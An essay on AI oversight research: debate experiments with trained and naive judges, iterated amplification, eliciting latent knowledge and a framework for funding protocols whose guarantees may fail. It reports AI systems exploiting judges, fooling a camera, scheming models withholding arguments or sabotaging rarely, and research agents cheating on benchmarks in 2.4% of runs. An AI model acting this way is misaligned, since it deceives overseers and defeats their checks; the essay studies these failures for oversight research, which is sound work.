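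At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points across all six sets of images. Testing only at full strength would not have shown why. The comparison with random play shows that consultancy did badly because strong consultants exploited the judge, and that debate mostly prevented this. Even at its best level of pressure, debate beat random play by less than three points.

The researchers then trained each judge on the protocol it would be judging, and debate's advantage disappeared. When the judge could see the class the agent had named, consultancy was right on 94.4% of the digits, and the two-turn debates were right on 93.4% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. On the clothing images, consultancy was right on 75.5% and the debates on 75.4% to 76.2%.

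In this experiment, debate protected a naive judge but did not make a well-trained judge more powerful, although the complexity argument for debate implies that it should. The protection is still valuable, because a real judge may not have practised on the protocol it must use. The null result with trained judges has fewer possible explanations than Guan and Hou's. The researchers acknowledge the two that remain. Larger judges might make better use of a debate, and randomly chosen cells are unusually informative in these images, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

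One version of the experiment failed when the researchers trained the judges only to say whether the agent's claim was correct. For ten of the 13 judges, the agents ended up naming the right class about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. Consultancy, the baseline, was among these failures, so debate could not have been the cause. The researchers traced the problem to the judges' training task and had them classify the image instead.

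### What to publish after a null result

A null result is useful to other teams only if they can tell which explanations it rules out. The report should include:

- Transcripts and prompts. The sample debate that Guan and Hou published explains more about the failure than their training curves do. A random selection is best, because hand-picked examples may not be typical.
- The judge's errors by type, before and after the debate, since accuracy can stay level while false approvals and false rejections both change.
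- The capability gap, along with the results of every control and baseline, including any that failed.
- The number of unreadable outputs and how the software scored them. In Guan and Hou's test without training, some apparently perfect scores came from an estimator that had not given a valid probability at all.
- The smallest gain that the result excludes.

The confidence interval shows how large a gain a negative result can rule out. Suppose a team tests a judge on the same 630 questions with and without debate. The judge answers 66 of them correctly only with debate and 60 only without it. Debate's advantage is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.4, so the team can say that debate probably doesn't add five points on this task with these models. If the team had instead used a different set of 300 questions in each condition, with 70% accuracy in both, the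 interval would run from −7.3 to 7.3, and the team could not rule out a five-point gain.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback* is a good example of how to report unclear results. One change in wording appeared to improve a model's results by 27.6 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 34.9 points or more for that model. The paper therefore says an effect of this size can "neither be shown nor ruled out", and reports such differences as estimates with intervals instead of findings.

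## What iterated amplification contributed to eliciting latent knowledge and other research

Ought's trials and OpenAI's book summaries left open whether iterated amplification works on hard questions. But researchers trying to find out what it would need posed problems that others now study without using amplification. The best known is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated it with an AI that guards a diamond and can fool the camera pointed at the diamond.

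### A person consulting copies of themselves

In January 2016, Paul Christiano described an ideal version of what amplification tries to build. In it, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

If Hugh is the finance officer, a separate copy of him handles each half of the budget, each quarter of it, and so on. At the bottom, 1,024 copies each look up one invoice, and the 1,023 Hughs above them each do one addition.

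Nobody can build HCH, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. In one buildable version, a model predicts what a person would say after consulting that same model. In another, the model learns to give answers that get high ratings from a person who can consult it while rating. Christiano guessed that the second version could be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it and that the first probably couldn't.

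Amplification's ideal lets researchers ask separately whether unlimited copies of a careful person would give good answers and whether training gets close to those answers. Even the answer to the first question is uncertain. Christiano expected ideas to compete and spread in a large enough group, and the ideas that spread best may not be true.

### When the overseer knows less than the model

In amplification, the overseer is a person helped by several copies of the current model. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why this team may not catch everything the model it trains does wrong, even though the team should be more capable than that model.

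Suppose a strong agent, B, wants a weaker agent, A, to produce a piece of work *y* with the highest possible true value, U(*y*). B gives A the reward B(*y*), its estimate of that value. If the estimate takes account of everything A knows about *y*, A does best by doing good work. Otherwise, A may get a higher reward by exploiting what B has missed. For example, A might be asked to write an original story but copy one from an obscure book. B may be the better writer and critic, but A knows which book it copied, and B would have to search every book to find out.

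This is the informed oversight problem. The overseer has to know whatever the model knows about how good its work is. B could demand an explanation with each story and mark down anything it can't follow. Christiano objected that this rewards explanations that convince B, and nobody has shown that those would be honest.

### Defining an overseer that knows enough

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer that is always at least as well informed as the system it oversees. He called this property ascription universality. Let A be a system that answers questions, such as HCH or a debate, and let C be any computation, such as a trained model. The definition has four steps:

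1. Find out what A believes by asking it.
2. Work out what C believes by any reasonable method. If C is a chess program, we can assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers good, although it never tells us.
3. Compare the two from the viewpoint of an observer. A dominates C if, whatever the observer learns about both sets of beliefs, the observer's best estimate of any quantity is the one they expect A to give.
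4. Call A universal if it can dominate every C, ideally with only slightly more computing power than C has.

In symbols, step 3 requires 𝔼[*X* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[*X*] | Φ]. Here 𝔼 is the observer's expectation, 𝔼ᴬ is A's, *X* is any bounded quantity, and Φ is what the observer has learned about the beliefs of A and C. If the observer learns that A expects the budget total to be $48.3 million and C expects $48.5 million, the observer should expect $48.3 million.

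A universal overseer would solve the informed oversight problem. For example, if an AI wrote a story and knew that it had copied a book, the overseer would know too.

Christiano called the definition preliminary, and it has clear gaps. He could not say exactly which methods of working out C's beliefs are reasonable. Whether a system is universal also depends on the observer, since a debate can't be universal for someone who knows a relevant fact that the judge doesn't. He thought that none of the practical systems he listed would be universal without further ideas, even if they could inspect the model's workings.

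One of his hard cases already resembles ELK. Suppose C makes predictions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with two people in it. C arguably has information about what they are doing, but only in terms of atoms. To do as well as C, HCH has to find a rule that connects patterns of atoms to people.

### Searching for what a person would need to know

Beth Barnes described another attempt in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. Imitative generalisation searches for information that would make people as knowledgeable as the model, whereas amplification depends on whether people can reason their way to what the model knows.

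Barnes's example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky stands on snow. In the new photographs, which have no labels, some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary image classifier may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on grass. Imitative generalisation works like this:

1. Search for a text *z* of instructions for labelling the photographs. Its score is log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*). The first term is how plausible a person finds the instructions. The second is how well a person who followed them would predict the known label *yᵢ* of each photograph *xᵢ*. Models that have learned from people's judgements estimate both terms.
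2. Give the best-scoring instructions to people, who use them to label some of the new photographs.
3. Train a model to imitate those people on the rest.

Suppose the descriptions "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky has white pixels below it" fit the labelled photographs equally well. If people find the first 1,000 times as plausible, it scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points, higher and is chosen. People therefore decide how to generalize from the labelled photographs to new cases, and the model only has to imitate them on cases like those it trained on.

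The main difficulty is how to write *z*. A text that contained everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and Barnes wasn't sure that text could convey something like protein folding. The alternative is a neural network with notes on what each part detects. But if someone mislabeled the snow detector "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the original photographs. To catch the error, a person would have to notice that the dog's ears and coat had no effect on the detector.

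Barnes suggested using amplification or debate to help people work with a very long *z*. Amplification was originally a complete training scheme, but in this proposal it would be one part of another scheme.

### Honest answers and human answers

Christiano narrowed the problem further in May 2021, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He considered a model that learns from people's answers and might learn either to answer honestly or to predict what a person would answer.

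In June, he summarised his two reasons to expect the second in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. If people make predictable errors in the training data, a model that predicts the errors scores better than one that tells the truth. And if the model already needs to predict people for other purposes, it can reuse that ability, whereas honesty may require a new mechanism for putting its knowledge into words.

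A collaborator's July post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identified many problems with Christiano's proposed remedy and ways to patch some of them. Christiano had also written about a model that represents the world differently from how people do. A note on that post now says that the December 2021 ELK report supersedes it.

### The vault and the two reporters

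In the ELK report, an AI controls a vault full of machinery that is too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if the AI followed a given series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they like.

A plan can produce a good video by keeping the diamond safe, but also by swapping it for a fake or putting a picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent which of these happens.

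Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, another part of the model that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope its answers will also be honest in harder cases. But training could produce either a direct translator, which puts the predictor's latent knowledge into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

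| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can supply training data, and the two reporters give identical answers in both. Mistakes in the labels even make training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, the translator disagrees with ten labels, while a perfect simulator disagrees with none.

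### Proposing schemes and breaking them

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a world in which it could fail, including how the predictor works and which bad reporter training might produce. The builder can reply that such a world is impossible, but not that it is unlikely. If the world remains possible, the builder has to propose another method.

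They chose this strict rule because a method that works on today's models might fail soon after models overtake people, leaving little time to find another. Working on paper also lets them examine many methods in the time it would take to run one. These are the three rounds about better training data:

| Builder's proposal | What it adds | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the result | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | A reporter can simulate an observer who checks for every trick people could think of. It still misses attacks that use physics people don't understand |
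| Use AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, to teach people more about the world | People can label attacks that use newly discovered physics | Ordinary training may pick up some knowledge far more cheaply than any assistant can explain it |
| Use imitative generalisation to give people the best model of the world that training can find | People no longer have to discover everything for themselves | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people can't use it to say where the diamond is |

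The second round matters most for anyone working on amplification. In it, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate and amplification work as well as anyone could hope, with honest assistants that explain everything they can. The remaining obstacle is that a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that just predicts its shape. They want a solution that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the predictor.

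The third round leads to what they call ontology identification, the problem of matching the AI's concepts to people's. They were unsure whether this problem made up 5% or 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

Since better data may not separate the reporters, they also tried to penalise the simulator for how it works:

- Penalise complexity. The translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator may grow more complicated as the predictor gets larger, while the simulator stays the same size.
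- Penalise computation. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But simulating a person may be easy enough on the training cases that this doesn't decide the matter.
- Penalise inconsistency. People can compare the reporter's answers in many similar situations. If it reports a theft only when the thief leaves a visible clue, it is probably simulating a person. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply.

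The consistency idea has a parallel in complexity theory. A weak checker who questions one prover can't settle anything beyond PSPACE, the class of problems that long debates can settle. With two provers who can't communicate, the checker can settle many more problems, because neither prover knows what the other was asked and it is hard to keep two false stories consistent. A reporter that answers about each situation separately is in a similar position to the two provers, so telling the truth might be its easiest strategy. Christiano and colleagues could neither prove this nor rule it out.

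"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes an approach for dealing with a powerful model at short notice. It would train a varied set of reporters, using different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter then has to be honest about each problem, but this stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms. The approach would also use debate and amplification to improve the labels, so the protocols have a role even in a project that doesn't rely on their guarantees.

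### What came from amplification and what was new

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) takes its requirement that the overseer know what the model knows directly from informed oversight. Its problem of finding the diamond is a new form of a problem from the work on universality, that of finding people in a simulation of atoms. Amplification also remains part of the larger plan that ELK is meant to complete, in which a person with AI help would use a powerful model's knowledge to judge possible futures. A solution to ELK would tell that person what was happening in each future.

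Universality required an overseer at least as well informed as any computation. ELK introduced a narrower goal, which is for the AI to truthfully answer plain questions that people already understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The AI doesn't have to explain ideas that people lack, so researchers can work on ELK without believing that hard questions split into easy ones.

The builder-breaker game came after amplification but slightly before the report, since Christiano described much the same method in March 2021. Christiano and colleagues relate it to a 2015 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on foreseeing how AI designs will fail.

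### What happened to ELK after 2021

In December 2021, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC then ran a prize competition for proposals. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the same video can come from a safe diamond or a stolen one, the simulator gives the same answer both times and the translator gives two different ones. But a reporter could presumably earn this reward by varying its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

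In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would accept. The difficulty was defining "reason" precisely. ARC's later work on heuristic arguments addresses a similar question by looking for explanations of a model's behaviour that are weaker than proofs but still support conclusions about it.

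A related project, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to work without a reporter. Ordinarily, the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible because the diamond is there. If it makes that prediction for a different reason, a monitor raises an alarm, without anyone having to identify the reason. In May 2025, David Matolcsi wrote about obstacles in another part of ARC's agenda, estimating very low probabilities, in a LessWrong post listed under *Eliciting latent knowledge*. This work aims to estimate how often a model would do something too rare to show up in testing.

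Other groups took a more empirical approach. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, credits ARC with identifying the problem and notes that researchers usually find out what a model thinks by asking it. The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for instance, whether a statement is true.

Christiano and colleagues had already explained why probing doesn't avoid the problem. If a single neuron represented "the diamond is in the room", a probe could find it easily. But another neuron might represent "a person would think the diamond is in the room", and the two would agree on easy cases. Testing a probe therefore requires cases where the truth differs from what an observer would believe, and where the testers know the truth by some other means. A probe that succeeds on such cases might still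 fail when a model's concepts are much harder to match to human ones.

By November 2026, none of this work had produced a solution that Christiano would rely on. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. For later models, he hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves during a period of very rapid progress. He puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

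That hope raises the ELK problem again, because people would have to judge whether the AI's solution works. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-written alignment research may contain errors that reviewers are especially unlikely to catch, and arguments that people can't evaluate. It names generalisation from easier tasks and scalable oversight as two leading candidates for training AI agents to do such work reliably. Christiano and colleagues described much the same two hopes in 2021. They wrote that optimists expected either that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones, or that techniques such as debate would be enough until weaker AIs had helped to solve the problem.

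### Other descendants

Recursive reward modelling applies amplification's recursion to judging answers instead of producing them. OpenAI presented its code critic as a first step towards it. Sandwiching is less closely related to amplification. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed it in March 2021 as a way to study supervision with existing models. It can test debate, a search tool or an ordinary chatbot just as well as amplification, so it owes more to the general goal of scalable oversight than to amplification.

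### Would anyone have posed ELK without amplification?

The best evidence that amplification led to ELK is the researchers' own account. Christiano and colleagues explain that ARC works on ELK because Christiano had explored obstacles to debate and amplification, and came to think that the worst ones arise even if those schemes work. The posts on universality, imitative generalisation and honest answers, written as the ideas developed, show the same progression.

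But according to this account, amplification's influence on eliciting latent knowledge was fairly indirect. Christiano's interest in ontology identification began with the worry that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals. This worry led to schemes based on imitative generalisation, which would learn what such an agent knows without building it. Ontology identification emerged as the main difficulty with these schemes.

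The evidence is stronger that others would have posed the problem anyway, because several already had. Christiano and colleagues credited MIRI researchers with working on ontology identification long before them. The earliest account they knew of, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, dates from 2011, five years before Christiano described HCH. They found a counterexample in Yudkowsky's writing that was essentially the same as the human simulator, and considered John Wentworth's "pointers problem" essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They described their focus on models trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as mostly a difference of framing.

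The vault example doesn't depend on amplification either. It starts with a model that learns from human labels, as in RLHF, and introduces the two reporters before any suggestion of splitting a question or consulting a copy of the model. A researcher who had only worked on RLHF could have come up with the same example.

Amplification probably wasn't necessary for finding the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but it led Christiano to the problem and shaped the version that other groups adopted. Its clearest direct contribution is the second round of the builder-breaker game. Arguing that supervision can fail even with honest, capable assistants required first working out in detail what such assistants could do.

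## Deciding whether a protocol is worth funding if its guarantee may fail

Amplification led Christiano to a new research problem without ever proving itself on hard questions, but a funder can't budget for that kind of luck. Before paying for work on debate, amplification or prover-verifier games, a funder or research lead should estimate six things:

- the chance that the guarantee holds, and arrives in time for anyone to use it
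- the value of a working guarantee
- the remaining value, meaning what the project would still be worth without the guarantee, and how likely that value is to appear
- the share of the remaining value that is additional, meaning that it would not have come about without the project
- the cost, counted as what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere
- the harm from false confidence, which occurs when people trust a protocol that doesn't work and so take a risk they would otherwise have refused.

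### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. One unit is the good the project's budget would do in its next-best use, so funding the project means giving up one unit.

| Part of the estimate | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee holds | 5% × 100 | +5.00 |
| The guarantee fails but the work is still useful | 95% × 60% × 3 × 30% | +0.51 |
| Cost | | −1.00 |
| The guarantee fails and someone relies on it anyway | 95% × 2% × 100 | −1.90 |
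| Total | | +2.61 |

The 30% in the second row is the additional share. At these figures the project is worth funding, almost entirely because of the small chance of a large prize. The remaining value contributes as much as that chance only if the probability of a working guarantee falls to about 0.5%, where each contributes about half a unit.

The next table shows how this changes with the additional share.

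| Additional share | Units of remaining value, if the guarantee has a 5% chance | Chance of a guarantee at which prize and remaining value are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 1.03 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 1.71 | 1.8% |

Even if all the remaining value were additional, the prize would be worth about three times as much. A funder who accepts the 5% figure should therefore choose projects by how much they help the guarantee, and treat better labels or cheaper grading as a bonus.

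But 5% is probably the wrong figure for a single grant. Suppose that the whole field has a 5% chance of finding a working guarantee and that one more project raises this to 5.2%. The project contributes 0.2 units through the guarantee and 0.51 through its remaining value. The total of 0.71 is less than the project's cost, even if we ignore false confidence. If the additional share were 60% instead of 30%, the total would be 1.22 units and the project would be worth funding. Remaining value can therefore decide whether a single project is worth funding, even though it matters little when deciding whether to fund the field as a whole.

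### Estimating the chance and the prize

An estimate of the chance of finding a guarantee should account for whether researchers will find it in time. For example, if they have a 20% chance of finding a guarantee that holds in practice and, if they do find one, a 25% chance that it comes before developers build the systems it is meant for, the overall chance is 5%. Under forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two, such as Christiano's, the chance of finding it in time is small.

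Even people who work on these protocols give little reason for a high estimate. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in an August 2026 interview that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". He thought the leading companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

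Success may also be worth less than it seems. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who ran some of the early human studies, rejects the claim that solving debate would solve alignment. A safety case based on debate also needs evidence about what happens once the model is in use. The 100 units should therefore represent the value of a reliable training signal, not a safe superintelligence.

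### Estimating what is additional

A funder can estimate the additional share by asking who would otherwise do the work, and when. If a company would produce the same test set a year later, and it stays useful for five years, the grant adds one year of use, so the additional share is 20%. Software companies already sell AI code reviewers, so a grant to build another adds very little. A public collection of errors that those reviewers miss is likely to add more, because companies have little reason to publicize their own products' failures.

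The prize of 100 units also has to be reduced if another group would probably prove the same theorem a few months later. If the additional share is the same for both, it affects whether the project covers its cost but not which of them is larger.

Irving argues for an organisation outside the large companies largely because it could do work they wouldn't do themselves. The companies test their methods on the most capable models they have, but those models aren't superintelligent and, for example, can't keep up an adversarial exchange for more than a few turns, while people can argue for hours. Irving therefore wants to study the problems that would arise with more capable models, using mathematical models and small experiments that are each built to contain one such problem. He hopes to tell a company that one algorithm fails when a particular obstacle is present and another doesn't. The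 company would still have to tune and test the better one. Such a result is useful even if no protocol ever gets a full guarantee, provided the company wouldn't have found it anyway.

### The dispute over imperfect protocols

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. A funder who agrees with Yudkowsky should put the chance that a guarantee holds close to zero, and decide by weighing the protocol's value without one against the false confidence it could create.

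Irving thinks an imperfect tool can be worth having. He compares imperfect formal methods to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a wide range of speeds and sizes. Physicists found some of its limits well before they had a better theory. Similarly, a protocol might not settle a hard question but could show that the question lies outside the range where human judgement is known to be good. People would then decline to use the answer. This limits what they can get from the AI, which may have a better theory but be unable to prove it to them. Irving accepts that the approach fails if perfect answers are needed, for instance because rival AIs would exploit any gap.

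Critics reply, with some justification, that physicists know where they have tested Newton's laws, whereas nobody can say where human judgement about philosophy or unfamiliar technology is reliable. The analogy is much more persuasive for a task such as code review, where a team can measure where human judgement is reliable, than for questions about what a superintelligence should do.

Supporters also expect debate to help with early automated alignment research, in which AI agents do more and more of the work of making their successors safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers this setting. Supporters hope for a period in which other safeguards stop an agent from escaping or manipulating its supervisors, while debate catches the agent's subtler sabotage of the research. If there is such a period, a protocol that fails for more capable agents could still produce useful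 work before they arrive. One of the researchers behind the sketch concedes that the weakest part of the case is the claim that the setting tolerates errors, because the agent might persuade people to relax the safeguards.

The critics' most serious objection concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own and behaves well until misbehaving would serve that goal. Defenders of debate answer that a scheming model still has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour. This holds only if the model tries the better arguments during training. A scheming model could avoid making them, so training would never reward them. Suppose both debaters know a password that the judge could check. Random exploration would almost never produce it, so no reward would teach either debater to reveal it. Getting a model to reveal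 everything a judge could verify may be almost as hard as aligning it. Rare sabotage is also a problem, because a model that sabotages one task in 10,000 loses almost none of its average reward.

The critics have the better argument here, so a funder shouldn't count protection against a capable scheming model as part of the value a protocol keeps if its guarantee fails. A funder can count protection against ordinary reward hacking, since experiments have already measured some.

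Critics also object that debate could fail badly without warning. Defenders propose training models to sabotage work in a field similar to alignment, where researchers know the right answers, and seeing whether debate catches them. Later theoretical work on prover-estimator debate partly addresses the objection by making one kind of failure visible. Judge hacking still doesn't show up in the reward, so a project needs questions with known answers for as long as anyone relies on its results.

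### When safety work licenses more risk

The last objection is that work on debate could make things worse. If a protocol removes the visible failures and leaves the deeper ones, developers may release a system they would otherwise have held back. Officials who see several safety teams working on debate may conclude that experts consider it sufficient, when the teams may think nothing stronger is achievable.

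Rohin Shah, who worked on the 2024 experiments with AI judges, rejects this argument because it would condemn safety work in most other fields. Seat belts may encourage some people to drive faster, but safety work in those fields has still reduced overall risk. He also doubts that stopping all work on safe AI would slow the development of more capable systems by much. In 2024 he put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, so he didn't believe debate was displacing stronger measures. The critics answer that AI differs from cars because perceived risk can fall far more than actual risk.

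The dispute is about whether people would act differently without the protocol, which depends on its use. Shah's reply works well for a better code reviewer or a cheaper grader, since helping a contractor find more bugs won't lead anyone to release a dangerous model. It works less well for a safety case, which is meant to justify using a system, because a mistaken guarantee there leads directly to a decision that people might not have made otherwise.

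In the worked example, the value remaining if the guarantee fails is 60% × 3 × 30%, or 0.54 units. A 0.54% chance of causing a loss of 100 units would cancel it. A project worth funding only for its remaining value should therefore avoid claims about whether a system is safe to deploy.

Some donors will compare funding these protocols with funding efforts to slow AI down. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised statements on that choice until their positions had largely converged. Irving himself told 80,000 Hours that the time to slow down is now, so believing in oversight research doesn't commit anyone to opposing a slowdown.

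### Errors that pass review

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving and colleagues wrote at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, describes how honest mistakes could produce false confidence even if no model is scheming. Suppose AI agents study whether the next model is safe, and people combine the results into an overall risk estimate. Much of this work has no clear standard of success, and experts misjudge it in systematic ways. Training agents to satisfy those experts then concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to look.

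Some mistakes would also be unlike human ones. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but here an overly optimistic estimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone repeats the work.

Correct results can also mislead if they share an assumption. Suppose that before any research, people think the next model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers, none of which contains a mistake, then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are no evidence either way if it is, then the risk is 10% × 50% plus 90% × 0.1%. That is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher than if the papers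 were independent.

Debate and amplification work best when a conclusion follows step by step from its parts. They don't yet have a satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. Some parts will also remain judgement calls on which experts disagree. Splitting the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but researchers don't know how often that is true of alignment research.

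Given this warning, a funder should expect less value from using today's protocols to approve automated research. The funder should also place more value on a protocol that could combine correlated evidence, since few cheaper methods would do the same job.

### What automation does well already

Automated research works much better when a benchmark measures its success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose such tasks for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), partly because of the UK institute's argument. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

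For all ten kinds, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

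The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data imitating the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs they caught.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic is another reason for caution. The task was to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher, and the score was the share of the performance gap between them that training closed. According to Anthropic, two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, while agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reports that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the result on a production model.

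If agents can raise a benchmark score for a few dollars an hour, a grant that pays people to do the same will soon add little. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. For oversight research, that means finding tasks that are hard to judge but whose answers someone knows.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests testing a protocol on questions that only experts can judge, and on research finished after the model's training data ends, so that the outcome is known but the model hasn't seen it. Researchers could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. A project that builds any of these tests has produced something useful even if the protocol fails.

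### Choices that protect remaining value

It is safer to build a project from parts that work separately. A set of planted errors, a critic, a judge and the software that runs them can each be useful without the others. For example, a project could be one system worth three units or three parts worth one unit each, where the system and each part have a 60% chance of being useful. The expected value is 1.8 units either way, before allowing for additionality. But the single system has a 40% chance of producing nothing useful, while there is only a 6% chance that all three parts fail, if they succeed or fail independently.

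A project is more likely to be useful even if the protocol's guarantee fails when it takes on a task that someone needs done now and names the people who will use the result. But companies usually pay for what their customers need, so a grant for such a task may fund work that would have happened anyway. The best candidates are needed tasks that no customer is paying for, such as checking published safety evaluations or testing whether reviewers have stopped looking for errors themselves.

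A team that hopes to use debate for alignment research should also decide in advance which questions to ask. A system good enough for that work would be good enough to speed up the development of more capable AI, so there may be little time to choose the questions later.

A funded project should publish its baselines along with its result, including the cheapest one. If a single critique does as well as a full debate, other teams can use the critique and save money, so the project will still have been useful to them. The grant agreement should require publication whatever the outcome, since a team has little reason to report that its own method was unnecessary.

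A paper should state the limits of use next to its main result. An invented example might read: "With this critic, our judge missed half as many bugs in Python programs of up to 500 lines. We have not tested models that were trained against this judge. This result is not evidence that a model is safe to release." The statement should name the critic and judge models and the date, and it should no longer apply once either model changes. It puts Irving's comparison with physics into practice by recording where people have tested the method.

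### When to stop

A stopping rule saves money only if the team writes it before it has results to defend. The single grant that raised the chance of a guarantee from 5% to 5.2% fell short of its cost by 0.29 units when 30% of its remaining value was additional. Suppose a pilot costs a tenth of the budget and correctly identifies the 40% of such projects that will produce nothing useful. Stopping those projects saves the other 0.9 units in 40% of cases, or 0.36 units on average, which is just enough to make the project worth starting. Real pilots make mistakes, so the actual saving would be smaller.

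For an experimental project, sensible reasons to stop include these:

- The protocol doesn't beat the cheapest baseline by a margin set in advance, in an experiment large enough to detect that margin.
- The judge's approval keeps rising while accuracy on known answers falls, and one planned round of changes doesn't fix it.
- The gain disappears when the team moves to newer models.
- Someone else releases an equivalent tool, so that little of the remaining value is still additional.

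If people start relying on the results outside the stated limits, the team should correct them publicly and, if that fails, withdraw the tool. Someone who doesn't depend on the grant should decide whether any of these conditions has been met.

Theoretical work needs a different rule, because a failed pilot is weak evidence about whether a theorem is true. A funder can instead set a date to review a particular assumption and check whether anyone has weakened it or proved that it can't be weakened. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of human judgements a debate needs is a result of the second kind, and a funder could respond by funding ways to make arguments sturdier.
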